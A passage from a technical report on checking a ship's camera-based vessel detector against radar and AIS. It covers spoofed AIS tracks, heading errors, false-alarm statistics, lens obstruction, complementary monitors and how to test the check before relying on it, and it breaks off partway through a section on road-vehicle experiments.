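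False positions on the water are harder to remove. Schuler (2026) reports in *Electronic Fog of War* that false tracks showed ships sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. By August, 393 of the 642 transits logged through the strait, or 61%, had not taken place, according to the Windward analysis in PortNews' *Windward flags 1.24m false ship-to-ship meetings in bunker compliance warning* (2026). If 61% of the AIS vessels in a ship's comparison were false, a detector that finds 95% of real ones would leave 1 − 0.95 × 0.39, or 63%, of the AIS vessels unmatched, making AIS alone useless as a reference channel there.

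Interference with the ship's own receiver misplaces every AIS vessel in the image, while the comparison between camera and radar stays normal. A position error of 200 metres across the line of sight shifts a vessel by 6° at one nautical mile and by 3° at two.

Park and colleagues look for interference by finding anomalies shared by several ships. They mark position jumps that imply a speed above 30 metres a second (58 knots), and silences that last at least a minute and at least three times the vessel's usual reporting interval. They link anomalies less than 10 kilometres and 30 minutes apart into groups, and require at least 60% of the vessels in a group to be affected. They found 48 events with distorted positions, involving 134 vessels, and 98 with simultaneous silences, involving 340. They had no record of individual attacks to compare these with, so the events are suspected rather than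 confirmed interference.

A ship could run a smaller version of this test on the AIS reports it receives. If all of them stop, the cause is more likely the ship's own receiver than interference. Park and colleagues count a silence as interference only if messages keep arriving from outside the area. The speed limit alone would miss false tracks with plausible speeds, such as the straight lines near Hormuz, so the software should also check whether radar shows an echo at each AIS position. Once it suspects interference, it should suspend the AIS comparison and continue with radar.

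PortNews reports that ClassNK, the Japanese classification society, revised its guidelines in October 2026 to cover ships with systems that detect jamming and spoofing. The check could automatically suspend the AIS comparison when such a system gives a warning. But radar may not always be an independent fallback. Dagens PS reports that a Swedish navigation warning for the Baltic mentions disturbances to both radar and AIS.

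The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES), a more secure successor to AIS, carries more data and adds authentication, so a receiver can verify who sent a message. IMO adopted it in May 2026 as an alternative to AIS and expects the rules to enter into force on 1 January 2028. According to DNV, carriage will be voluntary, so ships will still receive unauthenticated AIS reports after that date. Authentication should make it harder to invent a ship or use another ship's identity, but it does not correct the position in the message. A ship with a spoofed satellite receiver would still send a false position, and the message would pass authentication.

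### Heading errors and a shifted camera mount

A heading error shifts every AIS vessel by the same angle, and its effect on the unmatched rate depends on the width of the association gate. The next table uses the earlier 2° gate and assumes a random bearing error of 0.6° and a healthy detector that finds 95% of vessels.

| Constant bearing error | Correct pairs outside the gate | Unmatched rate |
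|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.1% | 5% |
| 1° | 5% | 10% |
| 1.5° | 20% | 24% |
| 2° | 50% | 53% |
| 3° | 95% | 95% |

An error of half a degree barely affects the check, but the rate climbs steeply between 1° and 2°. At 1.5°, the detector appears to have lost a fifth of the vessels it used to find, although it has lost none.

Gyrocompasses have a known error of this size. A gyrocompass finds north from the Earth's rotation, and a ship's own movement north or south disturbs the measurement. The error in radians is approximately

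V·cos C / (900·cos φ)

where V is the ship's speed in knots, C its course, φ its latitude and 900 the speed of the Earth's surface at the equator in knots. At 20 knots due north at 60° latitude, this is 2.5°. The compass normally corrects for it, but needs the ship's speed and latitude, which often come from the satellite receiver. A wrong speed setting, or interference, can therefore bring the error back.

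This heading error changes sign when the ship turns from north to south and disappears on an easterly or westerly course. A shifted camera mount produces the same offset on every course and also affects the comparison with radar, which a heading error does not affect. Range can distinguish an error in the ship's own position, because the angular offset it causes shrinks with distance.

The software should calculate the median signed bearing difference separately for radar and AIS, using a wider gate of perhaps 5°. If the AIS pairs are 2° off and the radar pairs are not, the crew should check the heading against a second compass or charted landmarks. If both sets are 2° off in the same direction, the crew should check the camera mount. Once a landmark confirms the camera's new angle, correcting it in the software restores the matches.

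An alarm caused by a shifted camera mount is strictly a false alarm, because the neural network finds every vessel. It still needs a response, because collision-avoidance software that relies on the camera's bearings will put those vessels in the wrong places.

### Measured false-alarm rates

Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for a camera-health monitor on a ship. The nearest figures come from *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026), which describes a different kind of check, a shore-based one designed for cameras that guard ports. It compares the class that a camera assigns to a vessel with how the vessel moves, and flags the vessel if its speed, or the speed at which it approaches the port facility, is too high for that class.

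Reifschneider set the cutoffs using AIS tracks from the US coast during one week of June 2023. The AIS tracks stood in for radar tracks, so the results include no clutter or other false radar tracks. The images for the camera detector came from separate datasets, so the results include no camera errors either.

Each cutoff was meant to flag 5% of harmless encounters. The cutoffs for speed and approach speed were 21.9 and 10.9 knots for recreational craft, and 29.8 and 28.0 knots for passenger ferries. Classes with fewer than 50 encounters shared a cutoff. The software tested each vessel once a minute and counted a false alarm if any test exceeded a cutoff, so the false-alarm rates already account for repeated testing.

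Of 757 encounters not used to set the cutoffs, the two tests together flagged 37, or 4.9%. This is close to the 5% target partly by luck, because the target applied to each test separately. The speed test flagged 2.8% and the approach test 4.3%, and most of the vessels that failed the speed test also failed the approach test.

The false alarm rate also differs greatly between types of vessel. The tests flagged 31 of 253 recreational craft, or 12.3%, but only six of the other 504 vessels, or 1.2%. If the encounters were independent, the true rate for recreational craft could plausibly be between 9% and 17%. A port with only recreational traffic would therefore have more than twice the overall false alarm rate. Among harmless vessels that came close to the facility and sent enough reports for further tests, the speed test flagged 16% and the approach test 31%.

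Using a single cutoff for every class raised the approach test's overall false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 5.1%. The rate for recreational craft fell from 10.4% to 8.8%, but the test also flagged 12 of 151 ferries, which normally approach a port fast.

None of these percentages apply to a ship's camera check. Reifschneider also describes a check that raises an alarm when a radar track has no camera detection. This is much closer to what a ship needs, but Reifschneider assumes the check works and does not measure its false alarms. Still, because the rates are uneven, an operator who sets a threshold on mixed traffic should measure false alarms separately near marinas, in fishing grounds and offshore.

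### How many alarms are wrong

Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. A rule that raises an alarm at five misses in a window of 20 encounters detects 82% of degraded windows and raises a false alarm in 1.8% of healthy ones. If the detector is degraded in 1% of windows, then in 10,000 windows the 100 degraded ones produce 82 alarms and the 9,900 healthy ones produce about 180. About 69% of the alarms are false because healthy windows are 99 times as common as degraded ones.

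In a month in busy waters, the crew would see nine or ten alarms, about three of them correct. That proportion depends heavily on how often the detector is actually degraded, which few operators will know when the ship enters service.

| Windows with a degraded detector | Wrong alarms, five misses needed | Wrong alarms, six misses needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 85% |
| 1% | 69% | 36% |
| 5% | 30% | 10% |
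| 10% | 17% | 5% |

Requiring six misses makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but the rule then detects only 66% of degraded windows. Waiting instead for a second alarm in the next window gives a detection rate of 67% and adds two hours' delay in busy water. When 1% of windows are degraded, only about 5% of these double alarms are wrong, assuming the fault persists and the false alarms are due to chance alone.

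Waiting for a second alarm helps much less with the causes in this section, because they persist as a degraded detector does. Suppose that rough seas also raise the unmatched rate to 32% in 2% of windows while the detector is healthy. About 81% of single alarms are then wrong. Requiring two alarms in a row removes nearly all the false alarms caused by chance, but rough seas are as likely as a degraded detector to produce two in a row, so 67% of double alarms are still wrong.

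Counting only radar tracks that AIS confirms would remove most of these remaining alarms. But if half the vessels carry AIS, each window of 20 encounters would take four hours to fill instead of two.

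## Camera failures that the check does not see

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a camera detector can fail for hours before the check raises an alarm. It can also fail without any alarm because the unmatched rate hardly changes. This happens when there is nothing to compare the detector with, or when the comparison leaves out the objects that it misses.

### An empty sea

The CUSUM score does not change without eligible encounters, even if the camera fails. Suppose that faults begin at random, on average once every 1,000 hours, and that the detector was healthy when it last matched a vessel. After T hours without traffic, the chance that a fault has begun is 1 − e^(−T/1,000), which is 2% after a day and 15% after a week. The displayed unmatched rate does not change during this time, so the display should also show the time since the last match.

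When traffic returns after a long gap, a blind detector has to miss four vessels before the score climbs from zero to the threshold of 5, and the first of them may be on a collision course. Restarting the score at 2.5 instead reduces this to two misses. With a healthy detector, each restart has roughly a one in 25 chance of causing a false alarm before the score returns to zero. This risk is acceptable on an ocean crossing with only a few restarts.

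### Objects that radar and AIS do not report

A kayak, a small wooden boat, a person in the water or a drifting container may appear on neither radar nor AIS, and a ship needs its camera most for these objects. Lall, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Vision-Based Early Detection of Container Loss at Sea*, call container loss a persistent problem and note that the IMO now requires ships to report it.

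Suppose 100 large vessels and 20 small craft pass the ship, and radar tracks all the large vessels but only two of the small craft. A healthy camera detector finds 95% of the large vessels and 80% of the small craft. A fault then lowers the rate for small craft to 30%, so the detector misses 14 of them instead of four. Among the 102 radar tracks, the expected number of misses rises only from 5.4 to 6.4, and the unmatched rate from 5.3% to 6.3%. A threshold low enough to catch that change would raise false alarms constantly.

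The camera's resolution limits how far away the detector can find the smallest objects. With the NavEYE camera, a five-metre kayak seen side-on is 12 pixels wide at about 0.35 nautical miles. A swimmer's head, 25 centimetres across, reaches that width only at 33 metres. A healthy detector may therefore miss a person in the water until it is too late to turn, and comparing channels would not prevent this.

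### Vessels found but wrongly described

The check counts a match regardless of the box's label, but which vessel must give way can depend on the vessel's type. A powered ship generally keeps its course when another powered vessel crosses from its port side, but it has to keep clear if that vessel is fishing. If the detector labels a trawler with its nets out as a cargo ship, the collision-avoidance software may hold the ship's course, and the check still counts the encounter as a success. The class comparison with AIS catches some of these errors, but only for vessels with AIS.

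A single box can also cover two objects. *Are object detection assessment criteria ready for maritime computer vision?* (Prasad, Dong and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a kayak in front of a larger vessel. The check would match the box to the larger vessel's radar track and leave out the kayak, which is nearer and has no track of its own.

The lower edge of the box can reveal this error. In the earlier range example, the waterline of a ship one nautical mile away was 0.39° below the horizontal. From the same camera height, the waterline of a kayak at 300 metres is 2.4° below it, so the lower edge of the kayak's box is about 55 pixels lower in the NavEYE image. The software can flag a match when the range implied by the lower edge is much shorter than the radar range. Prasad and colleagues also scored ten example boxes by the position of the lower edge and the share of the vessel's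 width that the box covered. This method was right on all ten, while the usual measure, overlap in area, was right on fewer than half.

### Rain and spray

Liu and colleagues list rain as a source of interference for visible-light cameras, thermal cameras and both common types of ship's radar. Rough seas also affect both cameras and radar, because they throw salt water onto the lens and produce clutter in which radar loses small boats. When radar loses the same vessels as the camera, the check does not count them as camera misses.

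The next table uses a hypothetical set of 100 vessels, 50 large and 50 small. In clear weather, radar tracks all the large vessels and 40 of the small ones, and the camera detector misses 2% of the large vessels and 20% of the small ones. In heavy rain, radar tracks only 5 of the small vessels, and the detector misses 6% of the large vessels and 60% of the small ones.

| | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
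|---|---|---|
| Vessels that radar tracks | 90 | 55 |
| Vessels that the camera detector misses | 11 | 33 |
| Unmatched rate | 10% | 11% |
| Vessels that both miss | 2 | 27 |

The detector misses three times as many vessels, but the unmatched rate rises by only one point. The fall in radar tracks from 90 to 55 is a better warning, but it could also mean that small boats have left. A rain sensor helps to distinguish these causes. AIS keeps working in rain, so a comparison with AIS would show missed detections among vessels that carry it, but most of those are large.

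How much rain harms a detector depends on the images. In *WUTDet* (2026), a large collection of ship images, rain reduced accuracy more than fog, glare or low light did. *AegisBench* (2026) found a different order for detectors that look for people in aerial images. Three of these detectors lost at most 11% of their recall (the share of people they find) in rain, but all of it in low light.

### The DLR experiment with partly hidden ships

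In *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction* (2023), Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) measured what happens when something close to the lens hides part of a ship. They used ShipSG, a public dataset of 3,505 daylight images from two fixed views of a harbour lock in Bremerhaven, with 11,625 labelled ships in seven classes, such as cargo ships, tankers and tugs. They trained Faster R-CNN on 80% of the images. This widely used detector first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them.

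The test used 200 of the remaining images, containing 672 ships, with part of every ship covered by a blurred patch of noise. Each patch hid between 20% and 90% of the box around the ship, starting from the left, right, top, bottom or centre. The patches had five shades, from nearly black to bright. A detection counted as correct if its centre lay inside the ship's true box and its class was right. The usual overlap measure would have been unfair because a detector often draws its box around only the visible part of a ship.

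The results use the F1 score, which combines missed ships and wrong detections in one number:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false ones, including ships given the wrong class, and FN the number of missed ships. The average F1 score fell almost linearly, from about 0.9 without a patch to about 0.1 at the heaviest obstruction. But the score for cargo ships stayed near 0.5 from 40% to 90% obstruction, and Costa de Oliveira and colleagues could not explain why.

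Wrong classes and false detections were most common when the patch hid 50 to 60% of the ship. When the patch hid more, the detector increasingly found nothing. A check that ignores the class would count many of the wrongly labelled ships as matches, so the unmatched rate would understate the detector's errors at medium obstruction. At about 60% obstruction, correct detections had confidence scores like those of misclassified ships in clean images, so a cut-off chosen on clean images could discard correct detections.

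Every ship in the test images had a patch over it, so the figures give the loss for a ship behind a patch. They do not give the loss for a whole camera, because dirt on a real lens affects only the ships that pass behind it.

Later work has added milder obstructions, water droplets and combinations of faults. *Enhancing the dependability of autonomous surface vehicles through robustness benchmarking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 25 kinds of image damage, each at five levels of severity, to three collections of images from ports and waterways. The next table shows the average accuracy of YOLOv8n, a small and fast detector, over the five levels as a share of its accuracy on clean images.

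| Damage | SeaShips (shore cameras) | Singapore (mostly shore cameras) | Belgian waterways (barge and drone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droplets on the lens | 98.3% | 84.4% | 92.8% |
| Square patch on or beside the vessel | 86.3% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Low contrast | 57.0% | 52.6% | 45.3% |
| Droplets and low contrast together | 40.5% | 24.0% | 31.9% |

The patches did less harm than at DLR, partly because they were at most half the size of the vessel's box and at the lowest level covered only the water beside it. The combination in the last row matters more for the check, because the detector kept only 40.5% of its accuracy on the SeaShips images. It would have kept 56% (0.983 × 0.570) if the two effects had multiplied. Droplets may therefore leave the unmatched rate at its baseline on a bright day and cause serious losses once the sky turns grey, so a normal rate in good light does not show that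 the lens is clean.

Larger detectors kept more of their accuracy. YOLOv8x, the largest version, kept between 39% and 56% when images had both droplets and low contrast. Both experiments added the damage with software, so neither measures how often such faults occur at sea or how closely the simulated damage resembles real salt.

### Counting by image sector

An average over the whole image dilutes the effect of a patch of dirt. Suppose that an opaque vertical strip covers one tenth of the image, that encounters are spread evenly across it and that each vessel stays in one sector. With a healthy unmatched rate of 8%, the overall rate becomes

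0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 100% = 17.2%

This is just below 18%, the rate above which the score of the CUSUM test tuned to 32% rises on average. If the software instead divides the image into ten vertical sectors and keeps a separate score for each, the rate in the blocked sector rises from 8% to 100%. The next table assumes ten encounters an hour for each camera.

| Encounters counted together | Rate after the blockage | Encounters until the alarm | Time until the alarm |
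|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sector only | 100% | 4 | 4 hours |
| Whole camera | 17% | About 90 | 9 hours |
| Four cameras combined | 10% | About 600 | 15 hours |

Together, the ten sector scores give one false alarm in about 1,700 encounters, the same rate as the single overall score, because each sector receives only a tenth of the encounters. The software still needs the overall score for faults that affect the whole image, such as haze, because each sector alone would take much longer to collect the evidence. Running both the sector scores and the overall score roughly doubles the false alarms, but raising every threshold by 0.7 cancels the increase.

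If the detector loses a ferry for 6° as it crosses the image, finds it again, and then loses the next two vessels in the same part of the image, something is probably blocking the view there. The overall count may still record all three vessels as matches, because it requires a detection in only half of the images from the first minute. The software should therefore keep a result for each sector that a vessel crosses, and define the sectors relative to the camera so that they stay in place when the ship turns.

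The shape and position of the blockage also matter. A patch over the sky hides no vessels, but a smear along the horizon could hide every distant vessel while covering only a tenth of the image's height. Results would then worsen in all vertical sectors together, so separate counts for near and distant vessels would be more useful than counts by sector.

### Monitors that cover the gaps

Several other monitors do not depend on radar or AIS. Each covers some of the gaps and has its own.

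| Monitor | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lens and image-quality check | Dirt, droplets and fog, even on an empty sea | Faulty network weights, wrong classes |
| Horizon detection | A tilted camera or blocked bearings, even on an empty sea | A camera turned sideways |
| Test for unfamiliar images | New waters or vessel types | Misses in ordinary-looking images |
| Consistency over time | Small craft that the detector finds and then loses | Objects that it never finds |
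| Second camera | Faults of one lens, and missed small craft | Weather, or errors of a shared network |

**Lens and image quality.** A simple lens check can use the distribution of brightness in the image. *Partial Camera Obstruction Detection Using Single Value Image Metrics and Data Augmentation* (Costa de Oliveira, Niemi and colleagues, 2022) reports good results with the distribution's skewness, a measure of how lopsided it is. A dark patch changes the skewness by adding many dark pixels. Sunset and glare also change it, but unlike dirt, they move or fade as the ship turns.

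More elaborate methods train a second network to mark the dirty areas. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found that marking individual pixels worked better than judging the image tile by tile. They also found that WoodScape, a common dataset of dirty car-camera images, had imprecise labels and data leakage, meaning that the training data contained information about the test data. Published accuracies based on the original dataset may therefore be too high.

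An image can look poor without harming the detector. In tests by Wang and colleagues, YOLOv8n kept almost all its accuracy on coarsely pixelated images but lost about half of it at low contrast. A quality monitor that penalised both equally would raise needless alarms on pixelated images. The designer should weight each kind of damage by its measured effect on the detector in use.

**Horizon detection.** The horizon is visible even when the sea is empty, and the ship's motion sensors show where it should appear. *IceHorizon* (Pesotskaia and Zerman, 2026) compared six ways of finding the horizon in 10,005 ship-based images of icy water. The best method used a neural network to mark the water, then looked for the longest straight line. Its average error was 0.87° in angle and 3% of the image's height in position. For the NavEYE camera, that position error equals about 1.2° of tilt.

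The horizon detection method is too coarse to find a small tilt from one image, though the median over many images should be steadier. It found the horizon in only 42% of the image columns where it should have appeared. A gap in the detected horizon is evidence of dirt only if it stays in the same columns for hours and the method found the horizon there when the lens was clean. If a knock turns the mount sideways, the horizon stays at the same place in the image, so the monitor does not detect the change.

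Out-of-distribution tests measure how far a new image is from the training images, usually by comparing values inside the network. They could respond to an unfamiliar type of vessel even if radar and AIS do not report it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, advises looking for both single unusual inputs and gradual shifts in the data. Looking for gradual shifts is closer to what a ship needs when it enters new waters.

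In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) monitored a detector that finds road users with a laser scanner. The detector missed at least one object in 918 of 6,019 test frames. One monitoring method measured the distance from each frame to the 50 most similar frames without a miss. Given a random frame with a miss and a random frame without one, it ranked the frame with the miss as more suspicious 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was only 43.6% when using the detector's highest confidence score, probably because crowded scenes contain both more misses and more high scores.

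**Consistency over time.** The main experiment in the same work used a small network to track the values inside the detector over several frames. This raised the ranking figure from 68.6% for single frames to 70.4%. To catch 80% of the frames with a miss, the monitor also had to flag 50% of the good ones. On the test set, this means about 730 correct warnings and 2,560 false ones, so 22% of the warnings were correct. A ship could not act on individual warnings this unreliable, but an unusual rise in their number over several hours might still be informative.

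A simpler consistency check tracks the detector's boxes over time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker for road vehicles that drops an object after nine consecutive misses. On a ship, software could flag any object that is dropped this way while it should still be in view. This would flag a kayak that the detector found at 300 metres and then lost in spray.

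Two cameras with overlapping views can check each other on objects that radar does not track. If each camera detects 80% of the kayaks in range and their misses are independent, the first camera misses 20% of the kayaks that the second detects. If salt lowers the first camera's detection rate to 30%, it misses 70% of them. This increase is easy to detect, but only where there are enough kayaks. In practice, the misses will not be fully independent, because small, distant kayaks are hard for both cameras to detect.

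The cameras should be far enough apart that the same spray is unlikely to hit both lenses. If they run the same network, they share its errors, so a faulty software update could make both miss the same boats. A thermal camera with its own network avoids this, but bad weather can still affect it. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), standard infrared detectors lost much of their accuracy as simulated frost became more severe.

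## Testing the check before relying on it

Most of the alarm rates and delays given so far are calculations that assume particular miss rates and independent encounters. A test replaces these assumptions with measurements from the ship's own equipment. The tester first replays voyages recorded with a healthy camera and counts the false alarms. The tester then adds faults to the images and measures how many the check detects and how quickly. Finally, the check runs live at sea, where it records its alarms but cannot influence the ship.

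### Recording and labelling voyages

The recordings must include the camera images, because the detector has to process them again after the tester adds a fault. They also need the radar tracks before they are merged with AIS, the AIS messages with their arrival times, the ship's position and heading, and the visibility readings. Recording one half-megabyte image a second produces 43 gigabytes a day per camera. Moderate compression reduces detection accuracy only slightly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, YOLOv8n kept at least 95% of its accuracy on compressed images of ships.

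Software can label the added faults, since it knows when each one begins. People have to label the rest:

- The state of the lens and mount before and after each voyage.
- Every unmatched encounter in the healthy recordings, as a detector miss, a false radar track, a wrong AIS report, a pairing error or a hidden vessel.
- A random sample of matched encounters, because the software may have paired a vessel with another boat's box.
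- Every vessel and floating object in a random sample of images, including those that radar and AIS do not report.

The last task takes the most work, but it is the only way to find what all the channels miss. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a laser-scanner detector separately on the same road scenes and compared the results with 187,544 labelled objects. Of these objects, 31% were missed by both detectors. The next table shows the camera detector's miss rate, calculated from their results in two ways.

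| Distance | Missed, of objects the laser scanner found | Missed, of all labelled objects |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 16% | 19% |
| 10 to 30 m | 33% | 43% |
| 30 to 50 m | 47% | 62% |
| Over 50 m | 50% | 77% |
| All distances | 37% | 54% |

Comparing the channels can measure only the middle column. Beyond 50 metres, that figure is barely higher than in the previous band, while the true miss rate is 15 percentage points higher. The percentages do not apply to ships, but small craft that neither radar nor the camera detects will cause the same kind of gap.

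### Keeping voyages apart

The tester needs separate voyages for fitting the baseline, setting the threshold and running the test. All encounters from one voyage belong in the same group because they share a lens, a sea state, radar settings and often the same traffic.

Suppose a badly tuned radar raises the unmatched rate to 20% on one rough voyage. If the tester uses half of that voyage's encounters to fit the baseline, the baseline will put the normal rate in rough seas at 20%, and the other half will appear to confirm it. On the next rough voyage, with the radar well tuned, the healthy rate might be only 10%, and the check would miss a fault that doubled it. When Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict which sensor would find an object, they avoided this problem by splitting their data by scene instead of by object.

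The detector's maker should not have trained it on images from any of these voyages either. A detector usually does better on images it has already seen, so the baseline would be too low. If the operator wants to claim that the check works on a new route or in winter, the tester has to keep a whole route or season out of the calibration data.

### How many healthy voyages a claim needs

The tester fixes the threshold, replays each test voyage in its original order and counts the alarms. If the chance of a false alarm on a voyage is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent voyages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

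(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Thirty voyages without a false alarm therefore support the claim that at most 10% of voyages will have one. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 300 such voyages. If the 30 voyages contain 6,000 encounters, the tester cannot claim a bound of 3/6,000 per encounter, because encounters within a voyage are not independent.

By the same reasoning, a test of T months with no false alarms supports a false-alarm rate of at most 3/T a month, provided that false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate. If any occur during the test, it has to run longer to support the same limit.

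| False alarms during the test | Healthy operation needed to support "at most one a month" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months |
| 1 | 4.7 months |
| 2 | 6.3 months |
| 3 | 7.8 months |

A good check can easily fail the shortest test, which requires three months without a false alarm. If the check's true average is one false alarm every three months, it has only a 37% chance of passing. A test that lasts 7.8 months and allows three false alarms raises that chance to 74%. The tester should choose the length in advance, because extending the test after each false alarm gives a poor check extra chances to pass.

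Showing that a system prevents serious accidents takes far more data than these periods provide, because such accidents are much rarer than one a month. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that validating an automated driving function for highways may take 6.62 billion kilometres.

### Choosing the size of the faults

Wang and colleagues' benchmark is useful for choosing faults of a realistic size. Of its 25 kinds of image damage, 15 come from ImageNet-C, a standard set for testing image classifiers. The other ten suit ships: rain, droplets on the lens, sun glare, partial obstruction, five fixed pairs of faults and one random pair. Wang and colleagues tested 13 detectors from four families, training each one five times on clean images. As before, the results are shares of each detector's accuracy on clean images. The accuracy measure counts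 a box as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box well enough. On the SeaShips images, the average over all 25 kinds of damage ranged from 72% for the weakest detector to 85% for YOLOv8x. The next table gives results for YOLOv8n.

| Added fault | SeaShips | Singapore | Belgian waterways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 95.5% | 93.5% | 93.2% |
| Fog | 95.0% | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| Rain | 78.2% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
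| Rain and fog | 74.6% | 69.8% | 57.3% |
| Frost | 54.1% | 44.6% | 60.7% |
| Image noise and low contrast | 52.2% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

At the unmatched rates of 16% and 32% used in the threshold examples, the detector finds 87% and 70% of real vessels instead of 95%, so it keeps about 92% and 74% of its normal detections. In the table, glare causes a loss close to the smaller of these, and rain with fog on the SeaShips images causes one close to the larger. The comparison is rough because the accuracy measure also penalises false detections and wrong classes, but it suggests that both losses are realistic and that the test should also include a more severe fault that halves the number of detections.

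The same damage can affect two detectors very differently. With low contrast, YOLOv8n kept 57% of its accuracy on SeaShips, while RT-DETR-R50, a larger detector with a different design, kept 94%. The tester should therefore adjust the severity of each fault until the ship's own detector finds 87% of the labelled vessels, then 70%, and then about half. A useful starting point is Wang and colleagues' settings, which are 60 to 300 droplets per image, 2,000 to 4,500 streaks of rain, or a disc of glare with a radius of 50 to 90 pixels in an image 1,080 pixels high.

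The detector's training images also affect the result. Detectors trained on the Singapore images handled added fog better than those trained on the Belgian images, and Wang and colleagues think the real fog in the Singapore images explains this. If the maker has trained the ship's detector on artificial fog, the tester should use a different fog model, or the test may underestimate how much real fog harms detection.

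### Adding faults to a voyage

The benchmark damages single images, but a test over a voyage needs simulated faults that persist as real ones do. If the software puts an opaque patch in a new random place in every image, the patch might hide a given vessel 10% of the time. The detector would still find the vessel in most images, so the encounter would count as a match. A patch that stays in one place hides every vessel behind it, so simulated dirt and droplets should have fixed positions. Simulated salt should build up over hours or days.

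Simulated fog should reduce each object's contrast according to its distance, which the software can take from radar or AIS. A filter that dims the whole image evenly would hide too many near vessels and too few distant ones. The software can simulate a shifted mount by moving the image sideways. With the NavEYE camera, a shift of 1° is about 27 pixels near the centre. A faulty software update is also easy to imitate, for example by swapping the red and blue channels before the network processes the image.

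The open-source toolkit by Possenti and colleagues automates much of this for road vehicles. It has 94 fault routines, including 41 for cameras and 26 for radar, each with four severity levels. It can apply a fault to consecutive images and label each image with the fault's category, severity and affected component. Possenti and colleagues warn that the severity levels are not calibrated, so results show how sensitive a system is to a fault but are not safety figures. Radar faults are also useful in a ship's test, though the tester would need versions for marine radar. The tester can add them to a voyage with a healthy camera to see whether the software wrongly reports a camera fault.

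Each fault should begin at a random time. The tester replays the voyage with and without the fault, because an alarm that sounds at the same moment in both replays is a false alarm. The tester measures the delay from the start of the fault to the alarm, in both encounters and hours.

The share of faults detected within the delay that the ship can tolerate is a better measure than the average delay, which leaves out faults the check never detects. For example, if the check detects 12 of 20 faults after an average of 15 encounters and misses the other eight before the voyage ends, the average excludes the eight worst cases. If the check detects all of 60 faults on 60 independent voyages, its chance of missing such a fault is at most 5% by the 3/n rule. If it detects 54, the detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 96%. Ten faults added to the same voyage at different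 times do not count as ten independent trials.

Wang and colleagues used artificial damage because labelled images of real damage on the water are scarce. They cite work in other fields where results on artificial damage carried over to real conditions, but they call for tests on waterborne images. A tester on a fully crewed ship can help by spraying salt water on one camera's lens in good visibility while a clean camera beside it records the same scene. If the detector loses many more vessels with real salt than with simulated salt, the tester needs to change the simulation.

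### Reporting results by condition

Suppose the check detects 45 of 50 faults by day and 4 of 10 at night. The overall detection rate is 82%, but the rate is 90% by day and 40% at night. The night rate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 74%. A test report should therefore give the number of voyages, faults, detections and false alarms for each condition, such as light, sea state, visibility and type of traffic. It should mark any condition without enough data as untested.

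The check's results also depend on the threshold. In their work on missed road users, Yatbaz and colleagues reported false alarms at a range of detection rates instead of at one chosen setting. A ship's tester can likewise replay every voyage at several thresholds. An operator who finds the false alarms too frequent can then see how far the detection rate would fall at a higher threshold.

### Running the check live without letting it act

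Replay uses data that arrived safely and in order, but at sea, messages can arrive late, clocks can drift and the computer can run out of processing time. The live stage tests for these problems. The check sends its alarms only to a test log, and the crew keeps the same lookout as it would without the check. The tester then replays the day's recordings and compares the results with the live log. If an encounter gives different results live and in replay, the likely cause is timing or missing data.

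After an alarm, the tester asks someone to photograph the lens before cleaning it and to check the mount. Inspections at random times are just as important, because inspections prompted only by alarms would miss failures that didn't raise one. If sixty independent random inspections find no unnoticed fault, they support the claim that such a fault is present at most 5% of the time.

If real faults begin about once every 1,000 hours, a three-month trial will include only about two. The live stage can therefore measure false alarms reasonably well, but most of the evidence on detection has to come from replayed recordings. After the trial, the operator can rerun these recordings whenever the maker changes the detector.

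### Experiments on road vehicles

Few published experiments have tested this kind of comparison as a failure monitor, and those on road vehicles have large gaps. *FuzzRisk* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether disagreement between two sets of predictions tracks a detector's real errors. One set came from an ordinary object detector. The other came from a second network that estimated the distance of every pixel and software that searched the resulting map for nearby objects. Another program converted differences in position and distance between the two sets into a collision-risk score.

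For objects within 20 metres, this disagreement correlated with the detector's error against labelled objects at 0.46 for box overlap and 0.57 for distance. With looser matching limits, the correlations rose to 0.65 and 0.72. Disagreement was informative but far from a perfect measure of error. Liao and colleagues also counted how many of the detector's correct detections the second method confirmed, and how many of the detector's misses it found.

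| Condition | Correct detections confirmed | Missed objects found |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 75% | 30% |
| Simulated rain | 65% | 41% |
| Simulated snow | 36% | 35% |
| Simulated image noise | 58% | 47% |
| Night | 19% | 30% |

At night the detector found 795 of 1,290 objects, but the second method confirmed only 148 of them. A simple comparison would have made the detector look much worse than it was. Both methods also used the same camera images, so a dirty lens could impair both, a weakness radar and AIS do not share. In a parking simulation, a car that slowed when the risk score exceeded 0.5 avoided more than 80% of collisions, but Liao and colleagues do not report how often it slowed needlessly.

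A comparison between a camera and a laser scanner is closer to the ship's check because it uses separate sensors. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, put both on a model car one-eighth of full size. Their monitor compared the class, size and distance of objects inside a safety zone around the car. They tested three scenes in which nothing moved:

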